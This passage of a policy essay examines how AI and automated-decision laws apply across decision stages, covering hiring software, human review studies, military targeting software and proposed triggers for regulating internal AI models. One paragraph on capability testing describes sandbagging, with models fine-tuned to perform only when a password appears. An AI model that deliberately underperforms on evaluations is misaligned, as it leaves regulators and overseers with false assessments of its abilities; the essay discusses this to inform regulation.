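Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good business reason. The practice can come at any stage of a decision and need not be automated, so the law doesn't need to define automation. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a two-stage promotion process in Connecticut. State employees had to pass a written test before the state would consider them for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The court rejected that defence because the test had still kept people from reaching the second stage.

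*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the same law applies to a software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform, and all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, in 2023.

Workday, like SCHUFA, argued that it only supplies tools and that its customers make the decisions, in this case whom to hire. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims go ahead, reasoning that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed its software their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The judge distinguished this from using a spreadsheet to sort candidates, which doesn't hand over any part of the choice. In May 2025 the judge also allowed the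 age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

These rulings allowed Mobley's case to proceed without deciding whether Workday discriminated. They show that having a person at the final stage doesn't automatically protect the company responsible for the ranking. The employer and the supplier may both be liable, which also weakens the incentive to hand the activity to someone else.

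Discrimination law has weaknesses as a way to regulate rankings, because someone has to bring a case after the harm is done. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software ranked them, let alone how it treated thousands of others. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to cases based on unequal effects. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring such cases, but they have to pay for lawyers and fight to get the data.

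### One hiring tool under eight wordings

Suppose an employer uses the same scoring tool, run by an outside supplier, for jobs in Berlin, New York City, Los Angeles and Denver. In the first arrangement, the software passes on the top 50 of 1,000 applicants and nobody reads the rest. In the second, a trained recruiter reads all 1,000 files alongside their scores, can overrule the scores, and gives them 30% of the weight, less than the 35% each for experience and education. The legal wordings are ordered roughly from narrowest to broadest.

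| Wording | Only the top 50 read | All 1,000 read | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated, read literally | Covered | Not covered | In force |
| California privacy rules: "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered | Compliance due 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR after SCHUFA: someone "draws strongly" on the score | Covered | Only if the score settles nearly every case | In force; amendments under negotiation |
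| New York City: "substantially assist or replace", as the city defines it | Covered | Not covered if 30% is the true weight | In force |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Probably covered | Apparently due to start 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: listed use, with profiling never exempt | Covered | Covered | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| California civil rights rules: "facilitates" a decision | Covered | Covered | In force |
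| US discrimination law: any practice with an unjustified unequal effect | Open to challenge | Open to challenge | In force; less federal enforcement |

The order is only approximate because the laws measure different things. If an employer's form gave the score 30% of the weight but recruiters followed the score 98% of the time, the tool could fall under the SCHUFA test. It should also fall under New York City's, because the true weight would be much more than 30%. But anyone checking would see the form first, and an inspector would need the employer's records of scores and outcomes to discover the true weight.

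All eight wordings cover the first arrangement, so the employer gains nothing by claiming that a cut-off is just a list. It would benefit greatly from moving to the second arrangement, which requires no change to the software. If the recruiter really reads the files, the employer has paid for about a week of human judgement, which is roughly what the narrower laws were meant to secure.

A law with broader wording doesn't necessarily protect applicants more. Article 22 can prohibit a decision, and New York City requires an audit before an employer uses the tool. The civil rights rules and discrimination law apply whether software makes the decision or ranks people for a person to decide, but an employer may not learn that its ranking is unfair until a rejected applicant finds out enough to sue.

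## Can the final decision correct an unfair or mistaken ranking?

The person who makes the final decision can correct only the ranking's mistakes about people it put forward. A manager can turn down a weak applicant whom the software put on the shortlist, but can't hire a strong one whom it ranked 600th and left off. The effect of a rule that covers only the final step therefore depends on how many of the ranking's mistakes can still be corrected at that step.

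### Where a fair final step hides an unfair ranking

Suppose 200 qualified people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The software passes on 40 from group A and 20 from group B. A manager interviews all 60 and hires half of each group.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who pass the ranking | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
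| Share of interviewees who get a job | 20 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Share of applicants who get a job | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |

An auditor who checked only the manager's decisions would find a hiring rate of 50% for both groups. But applicants from group B get jobs at half the rate of applicants from group A, entirely because of the ranking.

The manager could even out the totals by hiring 15 people from each group. That would mean hiring 37.5% of the interviewees from group A and 75% of those from group B, and choosing people by group is often illegal. The manager would also have to know that the gap existed. A shortlist of 40 people from group A and 20 from group B looks fine if twice as many people from group A applied, but the shortlist doesn't include the number of applicants. If the ranking had passed only 10 people from group B, the manager couldn't have hired 15 of them.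 However the manager chose from the shortlist, the 80 qualified people from group B whom the software rejected would still miss out on the job.

Gaps at the screening stage have been measured in real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 15% of applications from Asian applicants and 26% of those from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. (Adverse impact is a statistical warning sign and doesn't prove illegal discrimination.) Because the algorithms always give the same result for the same application, the researchers could work out what would have happened if everyone had applied for every position. They found that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them.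 A fair-minded manager can't help an applicant whom the vendor's software has already screened out at that manager's company.

### When fairness multiplies across stages

A later stage can also cancel a correction that an earlier one made. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) imagine a company with 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority, with equal proportions of each group qualified. The company wants to interview 20 people and hire two. Because it believes the process is biased against the minority, it interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, which gives 15 majority interviews and 5 minority ones.

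If the company then treats all the interviewees alike, it will hire 1.5 people from the majority and 0.5 from the minority on average. But if it favours majority candidates three to one at the hiring stage, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2. Applicants from both groups then have a 2% chance of a job, as if the company had made no correction. Someone who looked only at the interview list would think the policy was still working.

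Whether equal 2% chances are fair depends on what the correction was for. If the company only wanted to offset its own interviewers' bias, it succeeded. If it wanted to offset a disadvantage that began before anyone applied, the interviewers' bias cancelled the correction.

The arithmetic is the same in both examples. The minority's relative rate at interview was 3 and its relative rate at hiring was 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1. For the 200 applicants it was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Bower and colleagues prove that relative rates multiply like this if three things are true:

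1. Nobody gets a job without passing the first stage.
2. The second stage's rates count qualified people who passed the first.
3. The first stage's rates count people who are qualified for the job itself, and not merely people who look good at that stage.

The third condition often fails because résumé software scores the résumé rather than the person's qualifications. Of the 100 qualified people in each group, perhaps 80 in group A have a polished résumé but only 40 in group B do, because fewer of them had careers advice. Software that passes half of the polished résumés from each group will pass 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. The supplier can truthfully claim that the software treats good résumés from both groups the same, and the manager can truthfully claim to treat interviewees from both groups the same, but group B still gets half as many jobs as group A.

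Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove a related result. If every stage selects both groups at equal rates, the final selection is equal too, but an equal final selection can follow very unequal earlier stages. The manager who hires 15 and 15 after a 40–20 cut is an example. (The US Supreme Court refused to accept a balanced final result as an excuse for an unbalanced test in the Connecticut promotion case.)

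Requiring fairness at every stage can make a selection less accurate. Emelianov and colleagues used three standard datasets to compare the best selection that was fair throughout with the best that was fair only at the end. The selection that was fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise, which could mean that 80% of the people chosen were suitable instead of 50%. The loss of precision from requiring fairness throughout was usually smaller when the software had information about each candidate's group from the first stage. When that information was hidden at first, selections designed to be fair only at the end came closer to being fair throughout. These results assume the decision-maker knows exactly how candidates' features relate to their suitability, which no real employer does.

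### Similar people, very different outcomes

Two groups can have equal averages even when similar people are treated very differently. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large after only two stages, even if each stage is fair by its own test.

Their simplest proof divides everyone into teams. The first stage picks one team at random, with equal probability. If one particular team was picked, the second stage gives everyone on it full marks. Everyone on any other team gets zero. Teammates always get the same score, but two equally good people on different teams can get the best and worst possible scores.

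A more realistic case is a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer in each. If it always puts minority recruits on a team with a stronger colleague from the majority, they will rarely be promoted, even though the hiring is fair and every promotion goes to the team's best performer. The company might form teams this way out of malice, or because it wants every minority recruit to have a mentor.

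Checking the whole process at once may not reveal the problem either. For example, two similar candidates, Alice and Bob, might each have a 10% chance of being hired, after which Alice would certainly be promoted and Bob never would. Their chances of promotion differ by only 10 percentage points when they apply, but by 100 points once they are hired.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that nobody can design the stages in complete isolation. They propose a first stage that stays fair under a range of later scoring rules. Whoever runs it needs to know that range (for example, that bonuses will depend only on a person's rank within the team) but not the exact formula. A company could then change its bonuses within the agreed range without redesigning its hiring.

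There may also be a filter before the ranking. A site that recommends jobs first retrieves hundreds or thousands of postings from millions, and then other models score them for each user. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, show that retrieval can prevent a fair result even when every later model is fair. They add that a separate engineering team may run retrieval and care mostly about speed and memory. An audit of the scores can't find the postings that retrieval drops, because those postings are never scored.

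### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Many policies on government algorithms rely on human reviewers to correct mistakes, which a reviewer who sees every case could in principle do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 of these policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. Green also argued that promising human oversight makes agencies more comfortable adopting faulty software and lets them blame front-line staff when it goes wrong. Green thinks agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

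Newer experiments support the first part of this critique. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants with similar résumés. When they worked alone or with an unbiased AI assistant, they picked white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the assistant favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some people followed biased advice even though they rated it as poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. The AI was simulated and no real job was at stake, so recruiters who have to work with the people they choose might be more careful.

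Professional expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will resist mistaken advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged about 73%, against 85% for the other doctors. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were roughly 23 points lower. The doctors probably noticed some of the errors, but not enough to make their review a reliable safeguard.

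*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight rules, because organisations usually buy software for tasks where they think it does better than their staff.

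### Insurance claims

Reviewers can't catch many mistakes if they have almost no time for each case. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was on the company's list of accepted reasons for the treatment. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for rejection. ProPublica (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, according to internal records, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken 5,000 hours instead of about 100.

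Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said that the check doesn't deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment, and that it uses simple code matching, not AI. These points affect how much harm the rejections did, since a patient who gets a bill is better off than one who gets no treatment. But they aren't evidence that the doctors weighed individual cases.

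Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the doctor only approves what the software has selected, the real decision happens earlier, when the software makes its selection. The requirement may not have caused this arrangement, because an insurer that wanted to save money would have sorted claims by computer anyway.

Pressure to agree with the software can also keep staff from correcting it. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (STAT, 2023) describes a tool that predicts how long older patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. For patients with a predicted average of 20 days, that leaves a margin of about five hours. UnitedHealth replied that the tool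 is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. Even so, an employee with a 1% target would have had little room to disagree with its prediction.

### When review does help

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

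The county's staff also made the results less racially unequal. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with the workers and would have been 20% without them.

These workers had two advantages over the hiring manager. The score came from administrative records, so the caller's allegations gave them independent evidence to check it against. The software also didn't remove any cases, so a person considered every report.

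A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, MASAI, also kept a person on every case. Software scored the scans of about half of the 106,000 women. One radiologist read each of the scored scans, and a second read those with the highest scores. The other women's scans each got the usual two readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that the radiologists who worked with the software found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The trial compared two complete procedures, so we can't tell from it how often a radiologist overruled a wrong score. But it shows that a ranking can improve the final decision when it directs people's attention and a person still reviews every case.

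Reviewers may also catch more mistakes if they form their own judgment before seeing the AI's ranking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs least, and busy employers may dislike them too.

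Review is therefore most likely to correct a bad ranking when the reviewer sees every case, has information the software lacks, can do the task well unaided, has enough time, and can disagree without being punished. None of these studies varied all five conditions in one workplace, so it is unclear which matters most. A reviewer who has plenty of time but only the software's information might do no better than Cigna's doctors.

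### Software that proposes targets

Military software can search intelligence for possible targets and pass them to an officer, who decides whether to attack. If the software proposes the wrong building, the officer sees the proposal and can reject it. In this respect, the officer is more like the child welfare worker than the hiring manager.

International talks have concentrated on weapons that need no such approval. In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, it excludes software that proposes a target and waits for an officer's approval.

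The wording may be broader than that. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. The new text requires only that the components operate together, and whether it applies depends on what the combination can do. Analysis software might then count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could supply one with targets. Governments might have to check its legality as they do for new weapons, though it isn't clear they intended this. The same program could also fit the description when its output goes straight to an armed drone but not when an officer approves each strike.

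The treaty's members met again in November and agreed on the 21st to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to the binding rules that the UN secretary-general and many countries wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". Løvold (2026), writing for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m., the draft would have had governments "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases were gone, reportedly because Russia objected. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text that most of the others support.

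A binding treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover software that proposes targets. It might then encourage armies to keep an officer who approves whatever the software suggests, much as a narrow rule on automated decisions can encourage an employer to add a recruiter who clicks "confirm". That would be displacement, but it hasn't happened yet, because there is no treaty to avoid and armies adopted this software for its speed.

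### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used one such program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day, that was one target every 86 seconds or less. Officers may have spent longer on each, since many can work at once and planners may have approved targets before the war. But former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

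On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) explains that the underlying error was the military's failure to adequately update its record of the site after it changed.

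How much Maven contributed is disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that the software recommended the school site as a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline overstates this finding by naming only the AI system. Much of this coverage may come from a single investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, credits the same findings to Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the review.

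Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon's investigation could settle some of this. It began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not published the results by late November.

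Petraeus may well be right, but a human decision at the end doesn't show that anyone could have caught the mistake. If the officer checked the proposal against the same outdated record that the software had used, even a careful check would not have revealed the mistake. The child welfare workers caught wrong scores because they had other information. In Minab, the officer would have needed a recent image of the site, or a colleague whose job was to look for schools.

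After the deadly strike on a school in Iran, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second program could help if it compared old records with new images and warned an officer when they differed. It would help much less if it relied on the same records as the first program.

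## What could a law attach to instead of a stage?

A law could attach a duty to what an AI system does, what it can do, who develops it, why a company arranged its work in a particular way, or what harm results. Each trigger is meant to provide stage-agnostic coverage, meaning that duties apply to a risky activity at whatever stage it takes place. American law already treats dangerous pathogens this way. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it possesses or uses ebolavirus for any purpose.

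The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents led several writers to call for AI rules that apply before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame how companies developed and tested the models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must address risky uses out of public view.

### What the system does

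A clause based on function might read:

> A developer must assess and control the risks of any AI system that does work the developer relies on, can access sensitive computer systems, or has weaker safeguards than the developer's public models. This duty applies even if the system is unreleased or the developer calls it research.

Kwon and Casper suggest these criteria to avoid the argument over what counts as research. The clause would cover Plover, which Tolmer's engineers use every day to write code, no matter how the company described that work.

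Some of the criteria are easier to check than others. People could argue about whether Tolmer "relies on" Plover almost as much as about whether Plover is "essential" to a product, the question that decides Plover's status under the EU's guidelines. But computer systems keep records of permissions, so an inspector could find out whether Plover can launch training runs or change the company's code.

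The GDPR already attaches to an activity, the processing of personal data, so an AI agent can trigger it by reading a customer's emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* predicts that agents running on remote servers will trigger the GDPR much more often than the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That act may not cover an agent that people use only through a website, but would cover the same agent if it came installed on a device.

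A duty can also target a single function. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which is Plover's main job. Such a narrow duty would not cover a model that only searched for software flaws.

### What the system can do

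A capability clause would depend on test results:

A law could apply to any model that tests show can do something on a published list, such as breaking into well-defended networks by itself. Anyone holding a copy would have to secure it, restrict its use and tell the regulator.

Kwon and Casper's examples of such abilities include sophisticated deception, working autonomously beyond set limits, and advanced skills in biology or chemistry. A trigger based on these abilities fits the risk better than one based on training compute, because it would cover a small distilled model that can hack and exclude a huge model that can't.

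The main weakness of tying duties to what a developer discovers about its own models is that it rewards companies for not investigating them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They think the damage could be serious because the public currently depends on developers to find out what new models can do. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

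A developer that does run tests can choose convenient ones. If a model scores 71, 62 and 40 on three hacking tests and the threshold is 60, a developer free to choose will report the 40. It could also train the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to show certain levels of performance only when a prompt contained a password, and compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions during official tests.

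A regulator could choose the tests itself and treat any untested model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Developers would then gain no legal advantage from not knowing whether their models are dangerous. But the regulator would have to exempt the many thousands of small, harmless models from testing. The obvious way is to set a size threshold, which developers could try to stay below.

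### Who the developer is

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.) A clause using their sample threshold might read:

> Anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year, must manage and regularly report on the risks of all their AI work.

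They leave the duties open. Lawmakers could require only disclosure, or could go as far as the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can do little to make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A lapse inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. At an AI developer, a flawed model may help to train other models or guard the company's computers, and its flaws can spread through that work. Some risks, such as the theft of a powerful training method or sabotage by an employee, don't come from any particular model.

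Attaching the law to the company also avoids arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the arrangement Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch, Tolmer would report at fixed intervals on any major new ability in anything it trains, stores or uses. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model, a new tool or a new training method.

They also discuss a hybrid: training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations would bring the whole company under the rules. California's and New York's duties on large frontier developers come close to this. The only federal version is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

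### Why the company arranged its work that way

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. The UK's general anti-abuse rule lets HMRC, the British tax authority, cancel the benefit of some lawful arrangements. It works in two steps, which Pinsent Masons explain in their guide to the rule:

1. Was a tax advantage the main purpose of the arrangement, or one of the main purposes?
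2. Was the arrangement abusive? It was if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action.

The first test is easy to meet, so most cases depend on the second. It protects any arrangement on which sensible people could disagree, and HMRC has to prove its case. Signs of abuse include a tax loss much larger than the real economic loss. A panel of independent tax specialists gives an opinion on each case, and the courts must take that opinion into account.

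An AI law could borrow the same structure:

> If one of a company's main purposes in making an arrangement was to avoid a duty, and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable, the duty applies as if the company had not made the arrangement.

The AI equivalent of an outsized tax loss would be a large fall in a company's duties with little change in what it does. An employer whose recruiter clicks "confirm" on 950 automatic rejections would fit that description. So would Tolmer if it trained two specialised models just below a compute threshold and had no technical reason to separate them.

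Heron is a harder case. Tolmer kept the model in-house so that the company could sell reports instead of access, and the board paper gives the rule as the reason, so Tolmer's purpose is clear. But many firms sell reports rather than access to their tools, and a court could easily find the arrangement reasonable. A purpose clause wouldn't cover Plover, because Tolmer kept that model in-house to stop rivals from copying it. Such a clause can therefore undo some displacement, but it can't close a coverage gap that nobody has tried to exploit, however dangerous the model.

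The usual objection to such a rule is that it is vague. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) warned, before the British rule took effect, that a test of reasonableness would create uncertainty for ordinary tax planning, and that a test of artificiality would be narrower. The problem would probably be worse in AI, because tax advisers can compare a scheme with decades of accepted practice, while nobody yet knows what counts as a normal way to run a frontier model in-house.

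### What harm results

A law could also wait until something goes wrong and then make the developer pay:

> A developer must compensate anyone whom its AI system seriously harms, at any stage and however careful the developer was.

Lawyers call this strict liability. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has proposed treating the development of advanced AI the same way. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was milder. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and allowed the state to sue those that didn't.

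Liability needs no definition of release, research or deployment. However, it works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Tolmer is worth $2 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage:

expected harm to the public = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

expected loss to Tolmer = 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million a year

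Precautions that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be an excellent bargain for the public but a waste of money for Tolmer. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference, if any insurer would cover the full amount.

### Which moves would each trigger stop?

A company can respond to a rule on one stage by holding an activity back, relabeling it, splitting it or handing it over. No trigger deals with all four moves on its own.

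| Duty attaches to | Hold back | Relabel | Split | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Covered | Covered if inspectors can see the real work | May miss parts that each look minor | Missed if the recipient isn't a developer |
| What it can do | Covered once someone tests it | Covered | May miss models that are dangerous only together | Covered if the regulator can find the recipient |
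| Who the developer is | Covered | Covered unless the company relabels its spending | Covered if the law counts related companies as one | Missed if the recipient is small |
| Purpose of the arrangement | Often missed | Covered if the label is a sham | Covered if there was no other reason to split | Covered only if the transfer is artificial |
| Harm caused | Covered, after the harm | Covered | Hard to prove which part did the damage | Recipient may be unable to pay |

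A rule on large companies would miss a five-person firm that downloads an open model and spends $3 million training it to break into networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread far behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. Their approach could still require the original developer to consider such adaptations before releasing the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests another partial remedy, which is for sites that host models for download to publish regular reports on how widely people use them. Those reports might show that an adapted model was spreading, but not what the firm did with a copy on its own machines.

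A large company that splits itself up is easier to deal with. Suppose Tolmer spends $1.2 billion a year on research and moves half of it to a new subsidiary, so that each spends $600 million. Banking regulators already add together companies under common control, and American labour law can treat connected businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a sudden reorganisation would be obvious because so few firms, perhaps five to ten in the United States, work at the frontier.

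Splitting an ability between models is harder to detect. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A capability rule would have to require tests of the combinations of models that a company actually runs, and a large developer may have hundreds.

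The function clause is hard to avoid by relabelling, because Tolmer would still rely on Plover if a person had to approve Plover's code. Small changes in wording could undo this. Yew and colleagues note that Workday has promoted AI policies that apply only if software is a "controlling" factor in a decision, which would let companies argue that a ranking merely informs the decision. They recommend that EU lawmakers state explicitly that the AI Act still covers a system when a company adds human review or conventional software.

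Widening the function clause from developers to everyone would stop companies from avoiding it by handing the activity to someone else. But an accountant who relies on a chatbot to check spreadsheets would then have to assess its risks, and so would millions of other people.

### Criteria that fit the risk and criteria that inspectors can check

Kwon and Casper identify a trade-off behind many of these problems. Functional criteria match the risk well, but regulators have to rely on companies' self-reports. Mechanical thresholds are easier to verify but may cover the wrong systems.

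Their example of a mechanical threshold is a limit on the total computing that a model uses to do its work. Suppose a model's internal use becomes subject to assessment after 10²² operations. At 10¹¹ operations per token, that is 10¹¹ tokens. Three companies might use such a model in these ways:

| Internal use | Tokens | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 engineers' coding agents | 10 billion a day | 10 days |
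| 4,000 salespeople asking one question a week | 4 million a week | About 480 years |
| One search of 300 networks for security flaws | 3 billion in total | Never |

The limit separates the engineers from the salespeople much more clearly than California's undefined word "extensively" does, and an auditor could check compliance against data-centre records. Kwon and Casper add that it would restrict how long a company could run a model before meeting its security duties. But the most worrying project uses only 3% of the limit. A harmless program that summarised documents all day could exceed it within weeks.

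Lawmakers can combine several kinds of criteria. The Future of Life Institute recommends several thresholds, any one of which would subject a system to extra scrutiny. A computing limit could cover the engineers' agents, while a function or capability test covered the network search. The function or capability test would still depend partly on the company's honesty, but to cheat, a company would have to lie about a specific fact, such as whether its model had access to hacking tools. Such a lie is easier to punish than a generous reading of "extensively".

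### What every trigger needs

When a company uses its models internally, regulators need information about those models to show that a law covers the company, but they can't demand that information until they know that the law covers it. Kwon and Casper regard New York's register of developers as a partial solution, but only a register of models would reveal Plover.

Each entry would also need the name of whoever is responsible for the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the exact boundary between a model and a system matters less than ensuring that an identifiable organisation bears each duty. The law should also state what happens to those duties when someone modifies the model. Otherwise, if three companies improve a model in turn, each could claim that the others are responsible.

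Records have to continue as the model changes. Kwon and Casper propose logs of modifications, test results and incidents that an auditor can inspect. A log would help most if the law required each version to be compared with the last assessed version instead of the one just before it. In the earlier example, Plover gained one percentage point on a hacking test with each of 20 changes. If the law required a new assessment after a five-point rise, Tolmer would have to reassess Plover after every fifth change under this rule, but never if each version were compared only with the one before it.

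Duties would continue after a model's first approval. New abilities, new high-stakes uses or a pattern of incidents could each trigger another assessment. Kwon and Casper also suggest periodic inspections and monitoring software that runs alongside the model.

Someone then has to check what companies report. The confidential summaries that California and New York receive could include the underlying test data and methods, as reports in banking and nuclear power often do. Outside evaluators could repeat some tests, but they would need a legal right of access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how companies' terms of service can discourage independent testing even of public models. An outsider can't test Plover at all without Tolmer's help.

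Employees may be the only other people who know that a company's report is false. According to the report cited above, existing whistleblower protections often apply only to violations of law. A company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Contractors often have no protection either.

Kwon and Casper list several possible penalties, including fines that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. A regulator could also stop a company from releasing other models until its internal ones comply. That would give Tolmer, which has other products to sell, a strong reason to report on Plover, but it would have no effect on a company that sold nothing.

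Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would make it harder for a developer to give two states different accounts of the same model.

### The case against covering everything

Full coverage would make research slower and more expensive. If a team of five runs 100 experiments a month and has to spend an hour documenting each one for the regulator, the paperwork takes about an eighth of its working time. A frontier developer could hire people to do it, but a university group or a start-up might run fewer experiments. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation, so closing all of them could prevent some of it.

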